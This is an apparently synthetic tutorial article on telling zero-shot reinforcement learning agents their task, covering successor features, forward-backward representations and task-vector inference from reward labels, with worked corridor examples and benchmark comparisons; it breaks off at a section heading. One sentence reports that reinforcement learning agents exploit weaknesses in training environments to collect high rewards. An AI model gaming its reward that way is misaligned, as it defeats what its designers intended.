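# Telling a Zero-Shot Agent What to Do: Reward Samples, Goals, Demonstrations and Language

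## What a pretrained zero-shot agent still has to be told

Zero-shot reinforcement learning teaches an agent how its environment works before it is given a task, so that it can then take on new tasks immediately, without more training. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as the controller of a simulated robot or a character in a game. Most agents learn a single task by practising until they score well on a measure their designers chose, and they have to practise again for a different task. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe the aim as an agent that reacts instantly to commands like "fetch this object while avoiding that area". Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, treat the approach as a possible route to behaviour foundation models, the equivalent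 for control of large models pretrained on text and images.

Someone still has to give the agent its command in a form it can use, a short list of numbers.

### States, rewards and the value of a policy

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward is a number attached to what happens, and in the usual set-up it is the only way designers tell the agent what they want. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, sums up the agent's task as finding the sequence of actions that maximizes the total reward.

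That total normally gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the average return it earns from there. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy has the highest value that any policy could have. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives these standard definitions. Conventions differ on whether the first reward belongs to the state the agent is leaving or the one it lands in. Everything below uses the landing state.

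For example, a corridor has four states in a row, s1 to s4, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent can stay or step left or right, and γ is 0.9. If landing in s4 earns 1 and landing anywhere else earns 0, the best policy is to step right until the agent reaches s4 and then stay there. From s3 or s4, the agent earns 1 on every step, so the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The first reward comes one step later from s2 and two steps later from s1, so their values are 9 and 8.1.

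Moving the reward from s4 to s1 changes the best values of s1 to s4 from 8.1, 9, 10 and 10 to 10, 10, 9 and 8.1. The best action also changes in every state. An ordinary agent that has stored only its values or only its policy then needs retraining, because it cannot work out from them what they would be under another reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, point out that one local change in the reward spreads through all the stored values, because each of them adds up rewards far into the future.

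There are two obvious ways around the problem, and both take a lot of computation. An agent can learn a model of the environment and plan with it afresh for each new reward, but planning is slow when there are many states. Each sweep of the classic method takes work proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Alternatively, one could list every possible reward up to some precision and learn all the policies in advance. Touati and his co-authors say that this makes zero-shot learning easy, if one ignores practicality. A scheme that takes less computation is possible because the policies have a lot in common. For example, learning to get from a to c is not a separate problem from learning to get from a to b and from b to c.

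### Counting visits instead of rewards

The common part is where a policy takes the agent. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, so that two states count as similar when their successors are similar. The resulting table, the successor representation, has an entry for every pair of states:

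M(s, s′) = Pr(in s′ after 1 step) + γ · Pr(in s′ after 2 steps) + γ² · Pr(in s′ after 3 steps) + …

M(s, s′) is how often the policy will land in s′ when it starts in s, with later landings discounted. These are the entries for three policies in the corridor, all starting from s1.

| Policy | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at s1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to s2 and stay | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
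| Go to s4 and stay | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to 10, the total discounted weight of all future steps. No reward appears anywhere in the table. To get the value of a policy under some reward r, multiply each entry by the reward of its state and add:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

The formula needs no new assumption, because the return adds up rewards step by step and the formula adds up the same rewards state by state. If landing in s2 gives a reward of 5 and landing in s4 gives −1, then starting from s1, the policy that walks to the far end is worth 5 × 1 − 8.1 = −3.1, and the policy that stops at s2 is worth 50. Evaluating these policies under another reward takes another round of multiplication but no new experience.

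An agent can also learn M from its own recorded transitions, much as it would learn values. The entry for s′ is 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the entry for s′ computed from the next state. The agent can therefore learn from every transition, with or without a reward.

A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so they can't all be listed as columns. The successor measure instead assigns a discounted amount of time to each set of states, and in a small world like the corridor it is the same table as before. A harder limitation is that M belongs to one policy. A designer can use it to evaluate that policy under a new reward, but it doesn't by itself give the best policy. Carvalho et al. add that M goes out of date when the environment changes, for instance when somebody blocks the corridor.

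### Describing a task by weights on features

A second way to avoid the long table is to describe each state by a handful of numbers, called state features and written φ(s). In the corridor, φ(s) = (1, x), a constant followed by the position. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of such features, so the weights define the task. Their examples are an animal whose appetite for food or water changes while its surroundings stay the same, and a manufacturer with a stable production line and fluctuating prices. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) calls the weights the "task vector". If z is the task vector, the reward is φ(s)·z, which is the first feature times the first weight, plus the second times the second, and so on.

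The successor features of a policy, ψ, are the discounted totals of φ along its path. One gets them by multiplying each entry of M by the features of its state and adding. For the policy that goes to s4 and stays, starting from s1, the table gives

ψ = 1 × (1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 2) + 8.1 × (1, 3) = (10, 27.1).

The value of the policy is then ψ·z. For example, z = (3, −1) gives a reward of 3 at s1, 2 at s2, 1 at s3 and 0 at s4. The value is 30 − 27.1 = 2.9, which matches the sum of the discounted rewards (2 on the first step, then 0.9 × 1, then nothing). Two numbers now replace a row of the table. The reduction is small in a corridor, but for a robot nobody could write down the full row, while a neural network can learn the shorter vector that replaces it.

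Barreto and his colleagues also had a partial answer to the problem of finding a good policy. The agent keeps a small library of policies with the successor features of each. Given a new task, it computes how much reward it would collect by taking each action and then following each policy in the library, and takes the action with the highest value. They proved that, if the stored successor features are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, and it can do better. Suppose the corridor agent has only learned to run to the left end and to the right end, and has the full table of visits for both. A new reward gives 1 at s2 and nothing elsewhere, but neither old policy ever stops there. In s2, staying gives 1 immediately, while stepping away and coming back gives 0.9, so the combined policy stays there at every step.

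### One policy for every task vector

A library grows with the number of tasks. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a single network that takes the task vector as an extra input. Every reward has at least one optimal policy, and every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that penalizes every other action. The paper therefore names each policy by a task it solves, so π_z is the policy that is optimal for the reward φ(s)·z.

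Training such a family needs no real task. The program draws a z at random and takes a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, s′), each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It then adjusts the network so that ψ(s, a, z) comes closer to φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′, z), where a′ is the action π_z would take in s′. The policy π_z picks the action with the largest ψ(s, a, z)·z. Because the policy depends on the network and the network describes the policy, training repeats these updates with many values of z until the two agree. In effect, the agent practises on an endless supply of made-up rewards. The hope is that the reward it gets later will resemble some of them.

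How much the family can do depends on φ. In the corridor, a task vector (a, b) stands for the reward a + bx. The constant a adds 10a to every policy's return, so only the sign of b affects which policy is best. If b is positive, π_z goes to s4, and if b is negative, it goes to s1. Infinitely many task vectors therefore give only two useful policies, neither of which stops in the middle.

So where should φ come from? Early work mostly relied on features that people had designed by hand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed that step with the forward-backward representation, or FB. An FB agent learns the successor measure as a product of two maps:

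M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) · ρ(s′),

where M now takes the first action as well, the policy in question is π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that lies at s′. The forward map F summarises where the agent will go from here, and the backward map B summarises how states get reached. Once training has put B on a standard scale, it plays the part of φ.

Splitting M in this way lets us find an optimal policy for a reward r from an average over the data. If we multiply both sides by r(s′) and sum over s′, F comes out of the sum because it does not depend on s′. This leaves a single vector z, the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. The value of π_z under r is then F(s, a, z)·z. By definition, π_z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z, so it always takes the best action according to its own values, and any policy that does this is optimal.

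This holds for every reward if the split is perfect, but a perfect split needs very long vectors. Touati and Ollivier prove that one exists in a finite environment if the vectors have more entries than there are state-action pairs. In a continuous environment, the vectors would have to be infinitely long. At any practical length, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B, which is a looser version of the restriction in the corridor. Later work changes the training but keeps z as the policy's input. For example, *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) trains F and B on recorded transitions together with the next recorded action, and derives the policy from F.

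### What is left to supply

After pretraining, the agent has a policy for every z but no basis for choosing one. The user must therefore supply z at test time, and there are four main ways to do this.

- Somebody puts reward numbers on a sample of states, and a calculation finds the z whose φ(s)·z comes closest to them.
- Somebody names a single state to reach, which amounts to a reward there and nowhere else.
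- Somebody hands over a recording of the behaviour, and a procedure looks for the z whose policy would behave in the same way.
- Somebody writes a sentence, and another model turns it into a video for the agent to imitate or into program code that computes a reward.

Whether all of this counts as "zero-shot" depends on the definition. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier use the term only when the reward is given as an explicit function, and call the agent few-shot when it gets scored samples, since those are data about the task. Di Ventura and colleagues rule out further training and planning, then ask how much other computation is acceptable. Their strictest standard requires that this computation not grow with the number of policies the agent has stored. Plugging in one z meets that standard, while searching through many candidates falls in what they call a fuzzy region.

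### Three places where an instruction can go wrong

A hotel guest fills in a breakfast card. She wants porridge made with water, because milk makes her ill, but she writes only "porridge, seven o'clock, honey on the side". The night clerk enters the order into a till that has a button for porridge but none for honey, and prints a ticket for the kitchen. The cook follows the ticket and sends up the porridge at twenty past seven, slightly burnt.

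The missing word about milk is a statement error, the gap between what a person wants and what the rewards, goal, demonstration or sentence expresses. The lost honey is a translation error, the gap between what the person supplied and the implied reward φ(s)·z, which the agent tries to maximize. Lateness and burning are agent error, the gap between what π_z achieves and the best that any policy could achieve on the implied reward. The cook is judged against the ticket, so if he had sent up perfect porridge at seven, made with milk and without honey, the agent error would be zero even though the guest would still be ill.

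Suppose a person wants the agent in the corridor to wait at s2. If she rewards s3 by mistake, that is a statement error, and no improvement in the agent will fix it. If she correctly rewards only s2, the features cannot express her reward, because a + bx is a straight line with no peak in the middle. The reward implied by any z will therefore differ from hers. Agent error is easiest to see with a task the features can express. For z = (0, 1) the implied reward is the position itself, and the best policy from s1 earns 27.1. A badly trained agent that stops one state short earns 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so its agent error is 8.1.

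Statement error is much older than zero-shot agents. Jeen notes that reinforcement learning agents exploit weaknesses in their training environments to collect high rewards, sometimes exposing previously unknown bugs. Translation error is more specific to agents that compress a whole reward into one vector. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that this necessarily loses some information about the reward, and that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

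The closest published counterpart to this division comes from Di Ventura and colleagues, who split an agent's total shortfall into reward, inference and approximation errors and bound each one. The match is only rough. Their reward error is a translation error and their approximation error is an agent error, but for FB agents their inference error mixes the two, since it includes the loss from an imperfect split of M. All three errors are defined relative to a given reward, so none of them covers the guest's forgotten milk.

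## Reward samples: fitting a task to labelled states

To set a task with reward samples, a person scores how good each state in a sample is. She doesn't need a recording of the behaviour or any idea of how to achieve it. Agents built on successor features usually fit the scores by least squares. Forward-backward agents use a shorter formula, which gives the same answer only under some conditions.

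### Fitting by least squares

An agent with features φ can only pursue rewards of the form φ(s)·z. If the labels do not have that form, some z will still miss them by less than any other. Least-squares inference squares the miss at each labelled state and averages:

J(z) = E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²],

where r(s) is the label and E stands for the average over the labelled states. At the lowest point of J, a tiny change to any entry of z makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

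E[φ(s) · (r(s) − φ(s)·z)] = 0.

Solving for z gives

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

E[φr] lists the average of each feature times the label. E[φφᵀ] is a square table of the average product of every pair of features, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for features that are large or that overlap. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the formula recovers the weights exactly.

In the four-state corridor, the features are (1, x), so a fitted reward is always a straight line. Suppose the person wants the agent to wait at s2 and labels all four states, with 1 at s2 and 0 elsewhere. The averages give two equations:

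z₁ + 1.5z₂ = 0.25
1.5z₁ + 3.5z₂ = 0.25

The solution is z = (0.4, −0.1), so the implied reward is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at s1 to s4. An agent that maximizes this reward goes to s1 and stays there. If it starts at s1, it earns 0 on the real task, while going to s2 and staying there would earn 10. The person specified the task correctly and the agent maximized the implied reward, so the whole loss is translation error.

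If she wants the agent at s1 instead, the fit is 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. It misses every label, by as much as 0.4 at s2, but the agent still goes to s1 and earns the most reward possible. A poor fit can still produce the best policy because a policy depends on which states score higher than others, and here the line happens to score s1 highest.

Now suppose the person wants the agent at s1 but her sample leaves out s1. The other three labels are all 0, so z is (0, 0), the implied reward is 0 everywhere and every policy is equally good. A small error in one label can then determine where the agent goes. If s4 is mistakenly labelled 0.001, the line slopes very slightly upwards and the agent goes to s4, as it would for a label of 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. In their experiments, Touati and colleagues rescale every z to a fixed length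 before the networks use it, which removes any remaining difference between a weak preference and a strong one.

### The forward-backward shortcut

A forward-backward agent skips the inverse and uses the average from the previous section, z = E[B(s)r(s)]. That formula can also be interpreted as a least-squares fit, which explains when it is safe to use.

Write C for E[BBᵀ], the table of average products of the entries of B. Touati and colleagues show that the forward map F gives the successor features of φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s), a rescaled version of B. For this φ, E[φφᵀ] is C⁻¹CC⁻¹, which is just C⁻¹, and E[φr] is C⁻¹E[Br]. The least-squares formula becomes

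z = C · C⁻¹E[Br] = E[Br].

The shortcut is therefore least squares on the rescaled features. Training already builds the correction into F, so it doesn't need to be applied again at test time. If C is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), then φ equals B, and the shortcut gives the same result as least squares on B. Training includes a penalty that pushes C towards the identity.

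The shortcut gives wrong answers on features without this property. With the raw features (1, x) and a reward at s2, the average of φr is (0.25, 0.25), so the implied reward rises from 0.25 at s1 to 1 at s4, and a successor-feature agent goes to s4, the wrong end. If we first subtract 1.5 from x and divide by 1.118, the second feature becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which has mean 0 and mean square 1. The shortcut then gives rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 again.

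The other condition is that the labelled states must resemble the training data, because the derivation takes every average over the same states. Suppose someone wants the agent to go to s2 but labels only s1 and s2, with rewards of 0 and 1. Least squares fits both labels exactly and extends the line to the unlabelled states, giving s1 to s4 rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the agent goes to s4. The shortcut leaves the unlabelled states out of the average, which amounts to giving them a reward of 0. On the standardized features, it gives s1 to s4 rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent goes to s1.

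This also makes the shortcut sensitive to where the person sets zero on her reward scale. If she labels s1 and s2 with −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, her preference between them is the same, but the shortcut now sends the agent to s4. If she had labelled all four states, adding a constant to every label would not have changed where the shortcut sends the agent.

### What the fit depends on

The features limit which rewards can be fitted, however many labels there are. A straight line cannot peak at s2, but adding one feature, x², makes this possible. The fit to a reward at s2 becomes 0.15, 0.55, 0.45 and −0.15, which is still far from 0, 1, 0 and 0 but is highest at the right state. The same three features also put the peak at the right state when the reward is at any of the other three.

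Whether a given number of features is enough also depends on the shape of the world. Touati and colleagues note that on a ring of any number of states, the sine and cosine of the position are enough to reach any state optimally. If we join the ends of the corridor to make a ring, these two features take the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and fitting a reward at s2 gives 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Two features work on the ring, though they fail in the corridor.

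A designer can also decide in advance what rewards may depend on. Touati and Ollivier gave the backward map only the agent's position, while the forward map received whole images. The agent can then represent any reward that depends only on position, linear or not, but no others.

The choice of labelled states can reverse the agent's behaviour even when every label is correct. When only s2 has a reward, the least-squares line slopes down if the average position of the labelled states is to the right of s2, and the agent goes to s1. If the average is to the left, the line slopes up and the agent goes to s4. Comparing φ(s)·z with the labels before running the agent takes little compute. It would reveal the errors in the fit of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not the problem with the line through s1 and s2, which matches both of its labels.

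Random errors in the labels do less harm, because they average out. Suppose each label carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the true reward is at s1, where the correct slope is −0.3. With one label per state, the error in the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the line slopes the wrong way about 9% of the time. With 25 labels per state, the standard deviation falls to 0.045 and the line practically never slopes the wrong way. A consistent error, such as one from a judge who always scores a leaning robot too high, does not shrink with more labels and is a statement error. Noise in the states is a separate problem, and Jeen found that random noise in the states passed to B makes a forward-backward agent misidentify the task.

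### The 2022 test

By 2022 researchers had proposed several ways of getting the features but had tested them on few tasks. Touati and colleagues compared eleven agents in four simulated environments: a point moving through a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. The maze had one task, reaching 20 goals, and the other three environments had four tasks each, such as standing, walking and running, for a total of 13. The tasks came from the Unsupervised RL Benchmark. The agents learned only from stored data, which three exploration programs, RND, APS and Proto, had collected without being given a task. One agent could learn only from the APS data, which left 403 combinations of agent, task and data, each run with ten random seeds.

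Ten of the agents used successor features and differed only in how they learned φ, and the eleventh was forward-backward. At test time each agent received 10,000 states with rewards, except in the maze, where the team computed z directly from the goal. The task vector had 50 entries, or 100 in the maze. The table gives returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, on the RND data for three of the tasks.

| Features | Training objective | Maze | Walker: walk | Four-legged: stand |
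|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 9 | 152 | 919 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuild the state from φ | 4 | 457 | 770 |
| Inverse curiosity | Recover the action from φ before and after it | 4 | 518 | 426 |
| Transition | Predict the next state | 8 | 607 | 973 |
| Latent transition | Predict φ of the next state | 8 | 30 | 830 |
| Contrastive | Match states that lie on the same path | 736 | 53 | 529 |
| Laplacian | Keep successive states close and others apart | 707 | 748 | 720 |
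| Low-rank, one step | Reproduce one-step transition probabilities | 759 | 818 | 552 |
| Low-rank, long run | Reproduce the long-run visits in the data | 532 | 853 | 944 |
| Forward-backward | Reproduce the long-run visits of every π_z | 710 | 760 | 815 |

The tenth set of features scored 59, 34 and 417 on its own data. A method also called APS learns these features by seeking diverse behaviour.

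Five of the agents scored almost nothing in the maze. The state there is little more than a position (x, y), so an autoencoder can rebuild it perfectly with x and y as its features. But as in the corridor, a weighted sum of these features is a flat slope, which cannot peak at a spot in the middle. Features that describe a state perfectly can therefore be useless for specifying a task. Touati and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how many independent directions the learned features used. In the maze, the five failing methods used at most 38% of the available directions, while the other methods used all of them.

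The four-legged robot shows the opposite pattern. An untrained, randomly initialized network scored higher at standing (919) than the forward-backward agent, so a test on that robot alone would have favoured the wrong method.

Features that model long-run visits may help because one time step barely changes anything in a physical system. Suppose two features start at 1, and one keeps 99% of its value at each step while the other keeps 99.9%. After one step they differ by less than 1%, so a model of single steps has little to learn from. Added up over a long future, they come to 100 and 1,000. Touati and colleagues suggest this as a reason why forward-backward agents did better than features fitted to one-step probabilities. On the cheetah's walking task with the RND data, the forward-backward agent scored 827 and the one-step features scored 29.

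The overall score is each return divided by that of offline TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the same data with the rewards for that one task. The forward-backward agent scored 81% on average and 85% on the RND data. Laplacian features came second with 74%, and only these two methods did well across all the tasks and datasets. The score can mislead because offline TD3 itself did badly on some data. On the four-legged robot with the Proto data, its returns were so low that dividing by them inflated the score for the transition features. The score also doesn't show how close an agent is to the best possible behaviour, since offline TD3 may fall well short of it.

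The comparison is otherwise fairly clean. The team tuned its settings by hand on one environment and one dataset and reused them nearly everywhere else, so no method benefited from tuning on each task. However, the environments were all deterministic and small compared with those real robots face.

### What later agents score

The 85% figure is now a historical baseline. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) trained agents on only 100,000 recorded transitions, where the original test had used at least 5 million. A forward-backward agent still reached 80% of offline TD3's score, on a partly different set of tasks and data. Two modified versions, which lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data, reached 137% and 150% of the plain agent's score. They also beat a similar algorithm trained on each task separately.

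In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) returned to the larger datasets to test a new agent called BREEZE. It learns values only from actions that appear in the data and picks its actions with a diffusion model, a kind of network also used to generate images. They compared it with agents including HILP, which arranges states so that the distance between them in φ matches travel time. The table shows their results beside those of the 2022 test, averaged over each robot's four tasks.

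| Data | Robot | Forward-backward, 2022 | Forward-backward, 2025 | HILP | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Walker | 654 | 661 | 665 | 693 |
| RND | Four-legged | 606 | 671 | 674 | 725 |
| APS | Walker | 600 | 517 | 643 | 637 |
| APS | Four-legged | 690 | 668 | 679 | 698 |
| Proto | Walker | 666 | 650 | 715 | 663 |
| Proto | Four-legged | 222 | 222 | 216 | 389 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2022 figures are plain averages, while the 2025 figures leave out the extreme runs and come from the best point in training, which nobody could identify without the test rewards. These differences tend to make the newer results look better. Even so, progress on the original tasks looks modest where data are plentiful, except for the four-legged robot on the Proto data.

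The gains are much larger when data is scarce. With 100,000 transitions from RND, BREEZE scored 525 on the walker and 474 on the four-legged robot, compared with 264 and 176 for the plain forward-backward agent. BREEZE still computes z as the average of B(s)r(s), so most of this improvement probably comes from better policy training rather than better use of the labels.

### Ten thousand labels

Touati and colleagues followed earlier work in using 10,000 labels. Jeen and colleagues kept that number as the upper limit and allowed a person to supply the reward as an explicit function instead, which takes a very different amount of effort.

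If somebody can write the reward as a program, labelling states takes almost no effort. The walker's walking reward, for example, combines an upright torso, a minimum height and a minimum forward speed, all of which can be read from the simulator. The program can score 10,000 states or the entire dataset. The difficult part is writing the program, which takes somebody who can code and can define good walking numerically.

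A person who labels states by eye at five seconds each needs nearly 14 hours for 10,000 labels, and another 14 for the next task. Someone also has to turn each state into a picture first, because a person cannot judge the list of 78 numbers that the agent receives as the four-legged robot's state. A sensor can replace the person for some tasks, such as an electricity meter when the task is to keep its reading low, but few household tasks have a suitable sensor.

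If the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features and the labels contain no errors, least squares needs only as many labels as there are features, provided the labelled states differ enough. In the corridor, labels of 3 at s1 and 1 at s3 are enough to determine the line 3 − x. Under the same conditions, the agents in the 2022 test would need 50 labels. The shortcut needs more, because it estimates an average over the whole dataset, and a small sample gives a rough average even when every label is right.

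Tasks with rare rewards need the most labels. If only one state in a thousand is rewarded, a random sample of 32 states will miss all the rewarded ones about 97% of the time, leaving only zero labels, as in the corridor example. With 10,000 labels, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 20,000. Someone who already knows where the reward lies can deliberately include those states and use far fewer labels, but must then keep in mind how over-representing them affects the formula.

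### Reading the labels with a trained encoder

Both formulas compute z from fixed features, without any assumption about which rewards people are likely to want. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a neural network that learns to compute z from labelled states. Their agent, FRE, needs 32 labelled states.

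Training starts with the network, before there is any policy. The program invents a random reward function and uses it to score 32 states from the data. An encoder network receives the 32 pairs of state and score, in no particular order, and outputs a z. A second network, the decoder, then has to predict the invented reward at other states from z alone. The two networks learn together to minimize

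the sum of (r(s) − decoder(s, z))² over those other states, plus β times a penalty.

The penalty grows as the encoder's output moves away from a standard normal distribution, which pushes the encoder to keep in z only what helps predict the reward. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

Once the encoder's error has levelled off, the program freezes the encoder so that each z keeps the same meaning while the policy learns. It then generates more rewards, encodes each one into a z, and trains a single policy, which takes z as an input, to maximize the corresponding reward. At test time, the encoder turns the user's 32 labelled states into a z, and the policy acts on it.

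The invented rewards are an equal mix of three kinds: rewards only for reaching one randomly chosen state, randomly weighted sums of the state's numbers, and small neural networks with random weights. This mix is FRE's prior over the rewards a user might have. In the corridor, a reward at s2 is not a problem, because the policy was trained on that reward and z no longer has to describe a straight line. The encoder could even infer something from the sample that left out s1. If all the invented rewards were of the first kind, zeros at s2, s3 and s4 would mean the reward was at s1. The other kinds make that conclusion less certain, and if a user's reward resembled none of the three, the encoder could assign high probability to a wrong z.

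Frans and colleagues compared FRE with a forward-backward agent and a successor-feature agent, which they gave 5,120 labels to match earlier practice. These are some of the scores, out of 100.

| Tasks | FRE, 32 labels | Forward-backward, 5,120 labels | Successor features, 5,120 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze: reach a place | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ant in a maze: move in a direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
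| Robot hand in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker: reach a state | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah: reach a state | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Walker: speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah: speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| All tasks | 57 | 24 | 18 |

The large overall gap combines the effects of better policies and the encoder's better reading of the labels. FRE trains its policy with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that avoids actions missing from the data, while the other two agents ran on Touati and colleagues' code with a different learner. The successor-feature agent also used the inverse-curiosity features, which had scored 8 or less in the 2022 maze test, where the Laplacian features scored between 432 and 707. That choice of features probably explains part of its failure in the ant maze.

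On the speed tasks, by contrast, the forward-backward agent scored roughly twice as much as FRE, or better. A reward for speed depends on only one or two of the numbers in the state, and few of FRE's invented rewards are like that. Frans and colleagues suggest adding random functions of speed to the training mix when the designer expects such tasks, but the designer then has to guess before training what users will want. They describe their own mix as somewhat ad hoc and leave open whether a best general one exists. Variety did help in their tests, where an agent trained on all three kinds of reward had the highest total score. It did so with only a third as much of its training spent on reaching states as an agent trained on nothing else.

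## Better ways to read a task from reward labels

FRE works only with an agent trained to use its encoder. An existing agent can also make better use of its labels, because only z has to change at test time. A program can search for a better z using the same labels, or the agent can collect labels while it acts and keep updating z.

### When the best fit selects the wrong policy

Suppose a person labels the four corridor states 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the agent starts at s2. The best policy is to step left to s1 and stay there, which earns 1 per step and 10 in total. Least squares gives z = (0.62, 0.02), so the implied rewards are 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. The agent therefore goes right and earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. The two fairly good states on the right outweigh the best state on the left because least squares weights errors in all states equally, including states the agent will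 never visit.

Any z with a negative slope would have sent the agent left and earned 10. Going left is also best from the other states, so the agent already had the right policy and only needed a different z.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, try to fix this kind of failure without retraining anything. Their method, BLS, keeps the features and policies frozen and changes only z. They start from a bound on the return an agent loses when it maximizes an implied reward r̂ instead of the requested reward r:

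SubOpt(r, r̂) ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞.

Δr is the difference between the rewards r̂ and r, and ‖Δr‖∞ is its largest absolute value at any state. ΔM is the difference between the discounted visits of the best policies for r̂ and r. ‖ΔM‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of ΔM over all states, for the starting state where that sum is largest.

In the corridor, the agent that goes right from s2 makes 10 fewer visits to s1 than the best policy, 1 more to s3 and 9 more to s4, so ‖ΔM‖₁ is 20. The largest error in the reward is 0.64, at s2, so the bound is 12.8, while the actual loss is 2. The bound is this loose partly because neither policy ever lands in s2.

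To prove this, we can write the lost return, −Σ ΔM·r summed over states, as Σ ΔM·Δr − Σ ΔM·r̂. The second sum is how much more the chosen policy earns on r̂ than the other policy. It can't be negative, because the chosen policy is the best one for r̂, so the lost return is at most the first sum. In the corridor the two sums are 2.58 and 0.58, and their difference is the 2 that the agent lost.

This step assumes exactly optimal policies, which a trained network never has. If π_z falls short of the best return on the implied reward by ε, the second sum can be as low as −ε, and the bound grows by ε. The theorem therefore covers return lost to translation error but not to agent error.

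The bound still shows what least squares neglects. An agent loses nothing if its implied reward is exactly right, or if the implied reward is wrong but leads to the same visits. Least squares works only towards the first, and even there it doesn't fully match the bound, because it minimizes the average squared miss while the bound contains the worst miss. In this corridor, the line with the smallest worst miss is 0.53, 0.47, 0.40 and 0.33, which happens to slope the right way.

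### How BLS moves the task vector

Nobody can compute ΔM at test time, because it depends on the optimal policy the agent is looking for. Tu and colleagues use a substitute based on two observations. Optimal policies tend to spend most of their time in high-reward states, and two rewards that rank the states in a similar order tend to have optimal policies that visit similar states. They present both as empirical regularities, without a proof.

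BLS splits the labelled states into a high group G, with labels at or above a threshold, and a low group N. It then adjusts z to reduce a soft-margin loss:

L(z) = log Σ exp(−φ(s)·z) over G + log Σ exp(φ(s)·z) over N.

Because exponentials grow so fast, the sum over G depends mostly on the high states with the lowest implied rewards, and the sum over N on the low states with the highest. Reducing L raises those lowest rewards in G and lowers those highest rewards in N, which opens a gap between the groups. A hard-margin version would use only the worst state in each group, so the search would leave out every other state on the wrong side of the gap.

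Left alone, this loss could pull the implied reward far away from the labels. BLS therefore adds a trust region, which is a penalty for moving away from the least-squares answer:

R(z) = E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_LS)²].

The total loss is L + λR. The penalty compares implied rewards rather than the entries of z, because only the reward that z represents matters for the policy.

In the corridor, with only s1 in the high group, adding a constant to every implied reward leaves L unchanged, so L depends only on the slope, and a lower slope is always better. With λ = 10 the lowest total loss gives implied rewards of 0.74, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.56, and the agent goes left and earns 10. With λ = 100 they are 0.63, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.67, and it still goes right. The switch comes at λ = 40. (The real method also rescales z and the implied rewards during the search, which this example leaves out.)

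The same example shows how BLS can fail. If the threshold is 0.8, then s3 and s4 join s1 in the high group, and the loss pushes the slope up, towards the wrong end. The loss also doesn't account for distance. Suppose the reward at s4 were 0.95 and the agent started there. Staying would give a return of 9.5, and least squares would correctly keep the agent at s4. BLS with λ = 10 and only s1 in the high group would send it left, for a return of 8.9.

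Changing z also can't give the agent a policy it never learned. The implied reward in the corridor is always a straight line, so no z makes s2 the best state. If the person wants the agent to wait there, BLS can't find a z that makes it do so.

### Results on goal-like tasks

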